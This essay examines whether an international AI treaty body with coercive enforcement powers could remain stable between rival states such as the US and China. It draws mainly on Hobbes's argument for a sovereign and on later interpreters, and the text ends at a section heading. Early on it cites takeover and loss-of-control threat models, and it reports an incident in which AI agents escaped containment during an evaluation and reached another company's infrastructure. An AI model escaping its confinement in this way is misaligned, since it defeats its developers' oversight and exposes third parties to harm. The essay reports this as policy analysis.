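# Can an international AI treaty body with coercive powers be stable without shared moral standards?

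## What is being proposed, and what exactly is the question?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some heads of government have proposed international agreements to limit the development of the most capable AI systems. Several proposals include a treaty body, an organisation that states set up to carry out their agreement. Some would give it coercive power, meaning that it could penalise a developer or a state, or physically stop its work, against its will. Such a body would need the United States and China as members, and their governments disagree about individual rights, how a country should choose its rulers and what a good society looks like. People who argue over whether the body could last often mean different things by "coercive", "stable" and "shared moral standards".

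No international AI treaty body with coercive powers exists as of December 2026. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a Foreign Affairs essay, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now that Washington and Beijing will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development.

### Frontier AI and the case for international control

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known in the West, and DeepSeek is a leading Chinese developer. Developers train a model by using specialised chips to process vast quantities of text and other data, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single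 step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so most proposals set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which training requires oversight or is forbidden. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Compute appeals to regulators because it requires physical hardware. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that about three factories in the world make the processor dies for AI chips. Scher also notes that one widely used chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them is hard to hide. Scher is less confident about detecting small data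 centres, and even less about checking whether a country has stopped research into better algorithms.

His institute's reasons for wanting control are among the more alarmed in the debate. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list four dangers: AI systems that escape human control, malicious use (for example to make biological weapons), war between great powers, and a lasting global tyranny. They regard loss of control as the default result if developers soon build systems that far surpass human abilities. Other experts dispute how likely or how close that is. However, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was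 far from an extinction, but it shows that a developer failed to confine its own system even before any customer had used it.

National law could deal with some of this. The argument for going further, as Scholefield and colleagues report it, is that harms from AI cross borders and that the chip supply chain, on which any checking would depend, is global. States are also racing each other, so a government that restrains its own companies has to worry that a rival will not do the same.

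That worry is why the United States and China matter most. They are home to most frontier developers, and by some measures they are close. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing that the top American model led by 2.7 percent in the Arena ratings as of March 2026. One ranking at one date proves little about overall strength, but if the two countries are close, a treaty that only one of them joined would restrict that country while leaving its competitor free. Each also suspects the other's motives. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), President Trump has claimed that stronger regulation could let China overtake America, while China accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly.

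### Three grades of coercion

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and many treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice. Companies are not normally parties, so a treaty's rules reach them through national law. No world police force exists to enforce those rules, so the drafters of an AI treaty have to decide who will. They have three broad options. Under domestic enforcement, each state punishes its own developers, as the treaty obliges it to. Under direct enforcement, the treaty body itself enforces the rules on developers. Under enforcement against states, the body, or its members acting on its decision, imposes penalties on a government.

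Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company in the fictional member state of Arland trains a model with four times that much compute by splitting the work among five data centres and declaring five separate runs, each under the limit.

Under domestic enforcement, Arland's regulator orders the company to stop, fines it and perhaps prosecutes its managers, and the treaty body receives a report. Governments already have this sort of power. Biometric Update reports that a US directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and that the company switched both off for everyone for 18 days because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. A treaty would add a duty to use such power on the world's behalf. Enforcement would then depend on whether Arland's government wants to carry out that duty when the offender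 is its own best company.

Direct enforcement removes that choice, at least on paper. The body's inspectors notice that the five runs are exchanging results, conclude that they are a single run, and order the machines off whether or not Arland's regulator agrees. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies with read-only access to code, messages and computing records. Such inspectors could catch the company in Arland but could not stop it. A legal right to shut machines down would put them in a stronger position, but they would still be on Arland's soil with Arland's permission. If Arland's police kept them out, the dispute would be with Arland rather than the company.

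At that point only enforcement against states is left, perhaps because Arland's government secretly paid for the run or has decided to protect it. Other members might stop selling Arland chips or impose wider sanctions; Scher also considers the destruction of infrastructure. Trager proposes a milder form of enforcement, in which an international standards organisation would certify states whose laws meet its safety standards and encourage trade in AI technology only among those states. According to a Bulgarian summary of his essay, *Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, it would send no inspectors into companies. One of his models is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering. It publishes lists of deficient countries, which prompt banks to stop doing business there.

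So coercing a state can be gentler in practice than closing a single data centre. What separates the three grades is whose will the enforcer has to overcome, and a great power's will is the hardest to overcome. Governments have not settled which grade they want. Twenty-two leaders signed a call in September 2026 for controls on frontier models, without the United States or China, and Singapore then proposed a UN convention. Biometric Update notes that a convention would still leave open whether an international body would have enforcement powers of its own. (Later sections take up the draft agreements in detail.)

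### Stability, effectiveness and legitimacy

An arrangement is stable if it tends to keep its members complying through changes in power, government and technology. Five calm years of compliance are weak evidence of stability, because a treaty may still fall apart the first time one member gains a lead over the others. Surviving a serious violation, a punishment and a change of government is stronger evidence.

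Barnett and Scher think a halt on frontier development might have to last decades, which would span many American presidencies and at least one change of leadership in Beijing. Personal goodwill between leaders cannot last that long. At their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told Xi Jinping that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Trump had two years left in office.

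Effectiveness, unlike stability, is about whether the arrangement achieves its purpose, which here is to prevent dangerous development. A treaty can last because it demands little. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Magliveras, 2026). The RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Members have little to gain by breaking commitments like these. The organisation may well last, but that would be almost no evidence about the prospects of a body that could shut down a data centre.

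A strict treaty can become undemanding if its limits stay fixed while algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, and that nobody changes the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. After five years, a model that once needed 32 times the limit can be trained within it, so members can build that model while complying fully. Revising the threshold would prevent this, and Scholefield and colleagues cite one suggestion to do so as often as every couple of months. But frequent revision may make the treaty less stable, because each revision reopens the bargain and gives a dissatisfied member an occasion to leave.

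Legitimacy concerns the body's right to rule, meaning whether those subject to it have good reason to accept its authority. Many public arguments about AI governance are about legitimacy. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in Shanghai, as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, likewise argues that the legitimacy of any framework depends on including developing countries and middle powers. But legitimacy is different from stability. An arrangement between Washington and Beijing alone might last for decades even if every other country resented it, and both might leave a body with scrupulously fair procedures. The philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy helps to produce stability, so it cannot be part of the definition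 of stability.

The hard question is whether an AI treaty body can survive among states with different values when the restraint it demands is a sacrifice for states strong enough to refuse. The easier question of whether any AI organisation can survive among such states is of little interest.

### Four layers of agreement

"Shared moral standards" needs the same treatment, because the phrase covers at least four layers of agreement.

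The deepest consists of full moral outlooks, meaning connected views about rights, the proper form of government and the purpose of human life. Nobody expects the United States and China to converge here soon. The American think tank NIPP describes the two countries' goals for the world order as fundamentally at odds. That is a hawkish reading from one side, but the two political systems plainly differ.

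States that disagree about nearly everything may still share a few prohibitions. Most have agreed to ban biological weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). One government may accept such a prohibition because it thinks leaving killing to a machine is wrong, and another out of prudence, because it distrusts the machine.

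A third layer contains norms of promise-keeping and procedure: agreements bind even when keeping them becomes inconvenient, an accused party gets a hearing, and members accept the ruling of an agreed judge. In the Arland case, the members might share a horror of uncontrolled AI and still disagree about whether five linked runs count as one, and about who decides. The belief that promises ought to be kept is itself a moral standard, whereas a voting rule is only a tool that parties can adopt without sharing an idea of justice.

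The thinnest layer is an overlap of interests, where each party wants the same outcome for its own sake. AI Frontiers' commentary argues that a US-China slowdown would need no goodwill or trust, because reckless development in either country endangers both. Strictly speaking, such an overlap is not a moral standard, though politicians often call it "shared values". It also depends on what each government believes the technology will do. If a superintelligent system would kill its makers along with everyone else, as Scher fears, each state has a selfish reason not to build one, but a government that expects to control the system will see a reason to build it.

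The answer depends on which layer of agreement is meant. The nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are evidence against the claim that a coercive treaty body requires its members to share a full outlook, since two hostile systems let each other's inspectors count warheads. But they don't refute it, because no body had the power to punish either superpower. Hardly anyone would deny that the parties need some overlapping interest, but that doesn't settle whether they need shared moral standards. People disagree most about the layers in between, namely whether states must regard a few acts as wrong, or their own promises as binding, before they can live under a common enforcer.

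Cooperation without coercion seems to depend less on shared moral standards. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which draws on 714 international policy documents, recommends working domain by domain without waiting for comprehensive agreement on principles. That is sensible advice for states that want to work together on particular problems, but it does not address what happens when one of them has to be punished.

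### Two opposed intuitions

Many people feel that force makes moral agreement unnecessary. A tax office can collect from people who don't share its idea of fairness. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, made the classic version of this argument, that agreements need a power strong enough to make people keep them. The idea is attractive for AI because frontier training depends on chips from a handful of factories. A state that would lose its supply by breaking the treaty has a reason to comply, whatever it believes about justice. On this view, disagreement about values is the reason to want an enforcer, since people who agreed about everything would hardly need one.

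The opposite intuition is that force among equals rests on agreement. A tax office can ignore any one taxpayer's opinions because the state behind it is far stronger than he is. A treaty body has no such state behind it. Its inspectors, its sanctions and any missiles belong to its members, and the two strongest members are also the most likely to commit serious violations. Before anyone punishes Arland, the others have to agree that it broke the rules and that the penalty is fair, and then accept the harm to themselves from imposing it. If Arland is a great power, that harm may be severe and the penalty may not work. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* cites American chip controls against China. Within a year of their tightening, a Chinese manufacturer was producing the sort of chip they were meant to block. Because those controls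 were one rival's policy and not part of a treaty, the example shows that a great power can work around pressure, but not that it would defy a rule it had accepted.

Someone who trusts in force can reply that the other members don't need a shared morality to act against Arland, because its secret model threatens them all. The other side answers that threatened states often prefer to leave enforcement to others, or to make a private deal with the offender, unless they also feel obliged to do their part. Both sides accept that someone must be willing to use force, but they disagree about whether self-interest alone can sustain that willingness for years against a state as strong as the enforcers.

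## Why does Hobbes think agreements need a sovereign, and does the sovereign need shared morals?

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the winners of England's civil war beheaded King Charles I. He wanted to know how to build a political order that would not collapse from within. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, he came to think that almost any government is better than civil war, and that governments that are not absolute tend to slide into it. So he argued for a sovereign, a person or assembly whose judgement is final and whose force no subject can match. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* describes this as a stark choice between obeying a ruler who answers to nobody and living in a condition close to civil war.

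Hobbes's argument bears on a treaty among hostile states because it starts from what people fear and want, and tries to derive both the sovereign and the rules of morality from that. Hobbes had just seen his countrymen kill one another over justice, religion and the good life, so he does not assume that people agree about such things.

### Why people fight without a government

In "Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery", the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes people in a state of nature, with no common authority over them. He argues that they would be roughly equal in strength and that none of them would be safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest, either by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. He finds people even more equal in wisdom. This equality leads to conflict, because people with similar abilities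 have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want something that only one can have, neither gives way.

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (an old word for distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain. Distrust makes them attack for safety, and it draws in people who have no wish to fight. A farmer may be happy with the land he has, but some of his neighbours enjoy conquest for its own sake, and he can't be sure which. If he only defends his own fields, the conquerors will grow stronger until he cannot hold out. His safest course is to strike first and master as many people as he can. His peaceful neighbours can't be sure about him either, so they reach the same conclusion.

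People also fight for glory. They want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and with nobody to restrain them they will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". A disagreement can therefore turn violent even when nothing material is at stake.

Hobbes calls the result war, by which he means all the time in which people know that the others are willing to fight, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody plants or builds when someone else may take the harvest. Hobbes doubts that the whole world ever lived like this, but he asks sceptics to look at their own habits. A man who lives under laws and armed officers still locks his chests, with only his children and servants about. The locks prove less than Hobbes wants, since one thief in the house is reason enough to lock a chest, but this is close to his point that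 a few dangerous people whom nobody can identify are enough to make everyone else arm.

### Why promises fail

In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that everyone in the state of nature has a right to use whatever means he judges necessary to stay alive. Almost anything might be necessary, so this amounts to a right to everything, even to other people's bodies. He thinks reason requires people to seek peace where they can hope for it, and so to agree to give up this right as far as others do the same. But nobody has a reason to go first, because someone who disarms while the others keep their weapons makes himself their prey.

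Hobbes calls an agreement a covenant when at least one party performs later and the other has to trust him. If both are to perform later and no power stands over them, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. Modern readers often illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. Suppose two neighbours agree to disarm. If both keep the agreement, each gets a benefit of 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each neighbour gains 1 by cheating, whether the other keeps the agreement (4 instead of 3) or cheats (1 instead of 0), so both cheat and each gets 1 instead of 3.

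If a ruler reliably takes 2 from anyone who cheats, cheating an honest neighbour brings 2, while keeping the agreement brings 3. Cheating a cheat brings −1, while keeping the agreement brings 0. Both neighbours therefore keep the agreement without becoming better people, and the ruler never has to collect a fine. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15, Hobbes says that the punishment must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenant. The ruler also makes it safe to perform first, because it is no longer reasonable to fear that the other party will cheat.

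Hobbes thinks some promises bind even without a government. In chapter 14 he says that suspicion of the other side voids a covenant only if it arises from something that happened after the covenant was made, since a fear that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing. He also holds that once one side has performed, the other must do its part. A prisoner freed in return for a promised ransom has to pay it, even though he promised out of fear.

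People don't always keep the promises they are obliged to keep. Hobbes considers two supports for a promise besides government. One is pride in keeping one's word, which he finds too rare to rely on. The other is an oath, which works through the swearer's fear of his own god. Oaths don't require a common faith, since two people of different religions can each swear by their own god. But Hobbes doesn't rely on oaths either, because he thinks most people fear other men more than they fear spirits.

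### The Foole's objection

In chapter 15 Hobbes responds to an opponent he calls the Foole, after the fool in the Psalms who says in his heart that there is no God. The Foole thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever he would benefit, especially if he would gain enough power to ignore what anyone else thinks or does about it. Hobbes confines his answer to cases where the other side has already performed or some power can compel performance.

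Hobbes argues that a gamble that happens to succeed was still unreasonable if the gambler had no ground to expect success. He also argues that nobody survives alone in a state of war. A man who breaks his covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies, so he can join or stay in an alliance only if the other members make a mistake about him, and it would be rash to stake his life on their mistakes.

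This reply appeals to interest and to nothing else. It is persuasive against someone who will need allies again and whose cheating they are likely to notice. It is less so against a secret cheat, and least of all against someone whose single breach would make him too strong to need allies. Hobbes does discuss that case, in the form of a rebel who seizes a throne. He answers that nobody can reasonably expect such a rebellion to succeed, and that a successful rebel teaches others to overthrow him in turn. That is a claim about the odds, and the odds are not the same for everyone. The reply also threatens to prove too much for Hobbes's purposes, because if keeping faith were always so clearly prudent, people might manage without a sovereign. (A later section asks how far repeated dealings can replace one.)

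### Private judgement

Hobbes thinks people would need a government even if everyone acted in good faith, because of what he thinks moral words mean. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan*, he argues that people call "good" whatever they desire and "evil" whatever they hate. He thinks nothing is good or evil in itself, and nobody can find a common rule by examining the things themselves. Even one person's desires change as his body changes, so people can hardly all agree in wanting any one thing. They disagree about what is reasonable in ordinary conduct as well as about matters of taste, and Hobbes argues that disagreement about conduct leads to disputes and finally to war.

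Two honest neighbours can therefore come to blows over a promise both mean to keep. Suppose they have agreed to share a stream fairly. In a dry summer, the one upstream takes what he considers his half, the one downstream considers it theft, and each is the judge in his own case. Hobbes distinguishes a question of fact, about what somebody did, from a question of right, about whether it broke the law. For the company in Arland, whether its five data centres exchanged results is a question of fact, and whether five linked runs count as one is a question of right. Unless the parties agree to accept somebody else's ruling, Hobbes writes, "they are as far from peace as ever". This judge cannot be one of the parties or anyone who would profit from one side's victory.

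Hobbes thinks people need a sovereign even if they share his laws of nature. These are rules that reason discovers for preserving life, such as keeping covenants, showing gratitude, pardoning those who repent, and claiming no right that you would deny to others. People can accept all of them and still disagree about what gratitude or an equal share requires. The laws also oblige people to act on them only when they are secure enough to trust that others will do the same. Until then, people are obliged only to wish for peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the state of nature as one of "perfectly private judgment", in which each person decides what is right for himself and for everybody else, and enforces his view where he can.

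In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, chapter 17, Hobbes asks why people can't live together without a ruler, as bees and ants do. He thinks this is partly because the private good and the common good coincide among insects, while people compete for honour, and many think they could govern better than whoever is in charge. People also have language, which a skilful speaker can use to make good look like evil. Hobbes also considers whether a large number of people could simply agree to be just. He replies that if they could do so with no power over them, all mankind could too, and there would be no need for government anywhere. He therefore doesn't base political authority on moral agreement, since people who had enough of it could do without the authority.

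The sovereign deals with private judgement by providing a common standard. Its laws settle who owns what and what is lawful, and people don't need to have accepted those answers beforehand. They do need to share a preference for peace over war, and Hobbes thinks they do. Since a world in which each follows his own appetite is a world at war, he argues, "all men agree on this, that peace is good". They may want peace for different reasons, such as a merchant who wants to trade and a monk who wants to pray.

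That preference may be a shared moral standard, depending on how one reads Hobbes's laws of nature. The merchant and the monk need not think that war is wrong, so they seem to share only an interest. But Hobbes calls the means to peace, such as justice and equity, moral virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars still disagree about whether his laws are advice on staying alive, commands of God or other moral imperatives. If they are advice, the sovereign depends only on shared interest, but if they are moral commands, Hobbes has relied on a thin common morality, including a duty to keep promises.

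### Creating the sovereign

In chapter 17, Hobbes explains that people set up a sovereign by covenanting with one another. Each person gives up the right of governing himself to the same man or assembly, provided that the others do so too. Each also agrees to regard the sovereign's acts as his own. Hobbes calls this authorisation, and he insists that it goes beyond consent because it turns many wills into one. An alliance for a single war would not be enough, because the allies start fighting one another once the enemy has gone or they disagree about who the enemy is. Hobbes also allows a second route to sovereignty, in which a conqueror spares those who promise to obey.

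The subjects make the covenant with one another, and the sovereign is not a party to it. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes concludes that the sovereign therefore cannot break the covenant, and that no subject can claim a breach as his reason to leave. This follows from the problem of private judgement. If the sovereign had made promises, someone would have to decide whether it had kept them. If the subjects decided, they would disagree and go back to fighting. If a higher court decided, people could ask whether it had exceeded its powers, and the same question would arise about any court above it. Hobbes would say that whoever makes the final decision is the real sovereign.

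Hobbes thinks the same sovereign must decide disputes, command the army, raise money, appoint officials and punish. A ruler who kept the courts but gave away the army could not enforce judgments, and one who gave away taxation could not pay the army. Hobbes blames the English civil war on the opinion that these powers were divided among the King, the Lords and the Commons.

Hobbes also makes the sovereign the judge of doctrines. The sovereign decides which opinions lead to war, who may address crowds and who examines books before publication, because Hobbes thinks people's actions come from their opinions. This suggests he doubted that punishment alone could keep order, since a ruler who could rely on it would have much less need to care what people believed.

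Hobbes limits the duty to obey, though, because he holds that nobody can give up the right to defend his own life. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he observes that even criminals who consented to the law are led to execution under armed guard, because everyone expects them to resist. In chapter 21, he says the duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if each subject may judge whether the protection is good enough, people seem never to have left the state of nature. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary, called the book a "Rebell's Catechism". A defender of Hobbes could answer that a subject who judges only whether his life is in danger has far less to decide than one who judges whether every tax is just. But Hobbes also seems to allow resistance when a subject's family or even his honour is at stake, which leaves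 much more to private judgement.

### Could people who break their promises create a sovereign?

Hobbes's argument appears to undermine itself. If people in the state of nature cannot keep covenants, they cannot keep the one that creates the sovereign. If they can keep that one, it is unclear why they need a sovereign to keep the others. In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), Jean Hampton used game theory to examine whether the argument could avoid this problem.

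Her solution is that people can create a sovereign without trusting anyone's promise. Choosing a ruler is more like settling which side of the road to drive on than like agreeing to disarm. Suppose two families would each accept either Anne or Bernard as ruler, but the first prefers Anne and the second Bernard. If both back Anne, the first family gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 2. If both back Bernard, the payoffs are reversed. If they split, nobody rules and each gets 0. Once the second family expects the first to back Anne, it does better by backing her too, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Neither family can gain by abandoning a shared choice, unlike the neighbours who agreed to disarm, who could each gain by cheating.

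Anne then needs power, which she has when enough people carry out her orders, especially her orders to punish. Most of these orders concern somebody else, so people usually lose little by obeying, and she can reward those who help. Hampton thinks covenants fail largely because people are shortsighted and overlook the long-term value of keeping their promises. But even shortsighted people can see the advantage of backing the ruler everyone else backs, so people who fail to keep their promises can still set up a government.

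If people support Anne because they currently find it worthwhile, they have hired her rather than surrendered to her. She will lose power if enough of them come to expect the others to switch to Bernard. Hampton therefore concludes that Hobbes's case for absolute power fails. She thinks this failure also exposes a flaw in every theory in which people permanently hand their power to a ruler.

Her account requires each family to prefer the other's candidate to having no ruler, though the families don't have to agree about justice. Suppose Bernard's supporters expect Anne to persecute them, so that living under her is worth −5 to them, which is worse than disorder. They will then hold out, and the families' dispute will no longer be a coordination problem.

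David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) presents the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma among fully rational people. The sovereign's job is then to change the payoffs, as the ruler with the fines does. Gauthier gives authorisation more weight than Hampton does because it entitles the sovereign to act for everyone, but that entitlement does not explain how people who distrust one another get the sovereign into place. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he proposed another way out of the dilemma. Rational people could adopt a disposition to keep agreements with anyone who shares it, provided that they can recognise it in one another well enough. They would then need a sovereign less. They would share a norm of promise-keeping, though Gauthier derives it from self-interest.

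Gregory Kavka argues in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986) that the main cause of war is anticipation, the fearful farmer's reason for striking first. He explains a ruler's power by what subjects expect of one another. Each obeys because he expects the others to obey and to help punish him if he doesn't. A tyrant whom everybody hates can therefore survive for years, because nobody dares to disobey first. But such power can also vanish in a week, once people start to expect others to disobey. Unlike Hobbes, Kavka argues that rational people would agree to a limited government.

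The dissertation *Contemporary Hobbesian Contractarianism*, which examines Hampton's and Kavka's books among others, finds this approach strong because it assumes so little about values. That is an advantage when asking whether enemies can set up a common power. But each of these theories assumes that people care a great deal about what a ruler can do to them.

### People who fear something more than death

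S. A. Lloyd, in *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's Leviathan* (1992), argues that Hobbes never supposed this. On her reading, he thinks some people have transcendent interests, which override the fear of death. A believer who thinks he will be damned for obeying the ruler does not give in to a threat of execution. In the disarmament example, a fine of 2 works because the neighbours value what the ruler takes from them. If one of them thinks God commands him to stay armed, and values obeying God at 100, no fine the ruler could impose will make him disarm. Lloyd's reading also explains why about half of *Leviathan* deals with religion.

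The text supports her well. Hobbes remarks in chapter 15 that most people would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. In chapter 18 he warns that if a ruler gives up control over doctrines, the fear of spirits will drive people to rebel. Later in the book he writes that the sovereign must teach people the grounds of its rights, because the terror of punishment cannot maintain them. He reasons that a law against rebellion obliges only those who already know that they ought to keep faith. But he also says in chapter 14 that fear is "the passion to be reckoned upon". These claims can all be true if fear restrains most people most of the time, while a minority who would die for a cause can still start a civil war.

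Threats therefore have to be combined with education. *The intrepretation of Sharon Anne Lloyd Hobbes´s political theory*, an article in Spanish, describes Lloyd's solution to disorder as partly realist and partly pedagogical. This education does not require everyone to adopt one religion or one idea of the good life. For example, Hobbes tells Christian readers that when a subject merely obeys a sinful command, the sin is the sovereign's and God will not hold the subject responsible. A believer who accepts this has one less reason to rebel and can keep his faith. In the 3:16 AM interview *Decriminalising Hobbes*, Lloyd describes Hobbes's morality as requiring people to be consistent but not to reach the same verdicts. Someone who condemns adultery in others but excuses his own does wrong, while someone who condemns it in nobody does no wrong by committing it.

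If Lloyd is right, the sovereign can begin without shared morals but cannot last unless it creates some, at least the belief that nobody has a duty to rebel. Hobbes's sovereign is well placed to teach that belief because it controls the preachers and the printers. An enforcer without that control would need people to hold the belief already. Even in England, Hobbes expected people to remember the lesson of the civil war only until they forgot their miseries, unless they were better taught.

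### What a Hobbesian would demand

We can derive from this the conditions a Hobbesian would set for any authority trying to hold people to their agreements.

1. There must be a final judge of both facts and rules. If the parties may set a ruling aside whenever they find it mistaken, they are still judging their own cases.
2. The judge must command force that no member can match, and the punishment has to outweigh the gain from cheating. When cheats often escape, it has to outweigh the gain by a wide margin. If inspectors catch one violator in four, a breach worth 1 calls for a penalty above 4.
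3. No member may leave on its own judgement. In chapter 18, a dissenter who rejects the majority's choice of sovereign gets no peaceful exit, because he remains in the state of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice.
4. The subjects must value survival enough for threats to move them. Those who put something else first need a reason to obey that they can find in their own beliefs.

Hobbes's ban on subjects leaving conflicts with his reliance on their desire to survive. People who care above all about staying alive will submit to a power that can kill them, but they will also desert it once they think it can no longer protect them. Hobbes found no one except the subjects themselves to judge when it can no longer do so.

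## Does the argument carry over from persons to states?

Hobbes's subjects are individuals, but the members of an AI treaty body would be states. If states without a world government are in the same position as people without a government, the body has to meet Hobbes's conditions to be stable, including a final judge, unmatched force and no exit. If their position is different, the body might be stable under weaker conditions, but it might be unable to meet even those, because states may be much harder to rule than people.

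### Kings as gladiators

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes himself compares kings to people in a state of nature, as evidence for readers who doubt that anyone ever lived in one. He says that kings, with nobody above them, stand like gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. Their weapons are the forts, garrisons and guns along their frontiers, and they keep spies in their neighbours' countries. By Hobbes's definition this is war, even when nobody is fighting.

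But Hobbes adds that kings who arm against each other also "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", so their hostility doesn't cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government. A farmer who lives behind a fortified frontier can plant in spring and expect to harvest in autumn because the garrison protects him, even though it frightens the farmers on the other side.

Hobbes returns to relations between states in chapter 22 of *Leviathan* (Renascence Editions, online), on companies, assemblies and other groups. He treats a league as made up of covenants, so if no power can enforce it, it is valid only until a member has just cause for distrust. He condemns most leagues among subjects of the same state, because the sovereign can already secure their rights and because he suspects their members of plotting. States have no sovereign above them, so he considers their leagues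 lawful and "profitable for the time they last".

Hobbes therefore thinks treaties are worth having, but he doesn't expect them to survive a large shift in power. *Hobbes and the Foundations of Modern International Thought* (Armitage, 2006) quotes his later dialogue on English law, in which a lawyer says that fear may keep two nations quiet for a time, "but upon every visible advantage they will invade one another". The equivalent under an AI treaty is breakout, a violation meant to reach a decisive lead before the others can respond.

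### Why Hobbes proposes no world sovereign

Hobbes describes kings as living in a state of war, but he never tells them to submit to a common power as their subjects did. His readers disagree about why.

Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, doubts that this was an inconsistency. Individuals unite partly to resist outsiders, but mankind as a whole has none. He adds that Hobbes may have thought anarchy among states worth accepting for the sake of order inside them, because the same army produces both. In Bull's example, states that scrapped all their weapons of war would still keep forces for internal order, and their neighbours would soon have to worry about those forces. AI has a similar difficulty, since a country that gives up frontier training will want to keep its data centres for ordinary work and could later use them to train frontier models.

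Bull finds a gap in Hobbes's theory. If people's own ruler can't protect them, Hobbes gives them no reason to resist a world government imposed by conquest, and *Leviathan* contains no argument for preferring a native ruler to a foreign one. If a decisive lead in AI ever allowed one state to overpower the rest, a consistent Hobbesian would advise everyone else to obey it.

The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* rejects the demand for a world sovereign, arguing that Hobbes never meant the comparison between persons and states strictly. Noel Malcolm argued along similar lines in *Aspects of Hobbes* (2002). Hobbes stresses the equality of individuals to show that without government their lives are constantly under threat. Once they have governments, the threat falls, and so does their motive for attacking people in other countries. His laws of nature still apply between states, and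 they include safe conduct for those who negotiate peace. But each state has these duties for the sake of its own survival. The essay compares them to a person's duty not to eat poisonous berries, which concerns the berries but isn't owed to them. On this reading, two governments can follow the same rules without owing each other anything, and each may stop when its own safety requires it.

Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, goes further and argues that equality has opposite effects on persons and states. It leads people to fight, because each hopes to win and a surprise attack may succeed. States with similar numbers of obedient subjects leave each other alone, because they can see that neither has much chance of an easy victory. Defeat is also less final for a state's population than for a person who is killed, because a conqueror can dissolve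 the state and take in its people as his own subjects.

The historian David Armitage doubts that Hobbes had much of a theory of relations between states. He reports that readers before the twentieth century knew Hobbes mainly for equating the law of nations with the law of nature, and that scholars made him the great theorist of international anarchy only after they came to see world politics as anarchic. Armitage also quotes Murray Forsyth, who observed in 1979 that students of Hobbes's political theory put external relations "on the fringe" of it. Silviya Lechner argues that realists, who see world politics as a struggle for power, misunderstand Hobbes's state of nature and exaggerate the likeness between individuals and states.

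According to Lang's *Thomas Hobbes and a Chastened “Global” Constitution*, Larry May thinks even Hobbes's gladiator passage leaves room for an association of states that looks after the welfare of their peoples. May relies on Hobbes's idea of equity, or procedural fairness, and on the English courts of equity, his model for a court that could correct a sovereign without overriding him. That model would suit a treaty body that hears complaints and issues rulings. However, the English courts drew their authority from the king, and an international court has no equivalent ruler to authorize it.

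Most of these readers agree that Hobbes could tolerate anarchy among states because a state can usually keep its people safe without a higher authority. That reasoning depends as much on the weapons of his time as on the nature of states.

### Four conditions for the analogy

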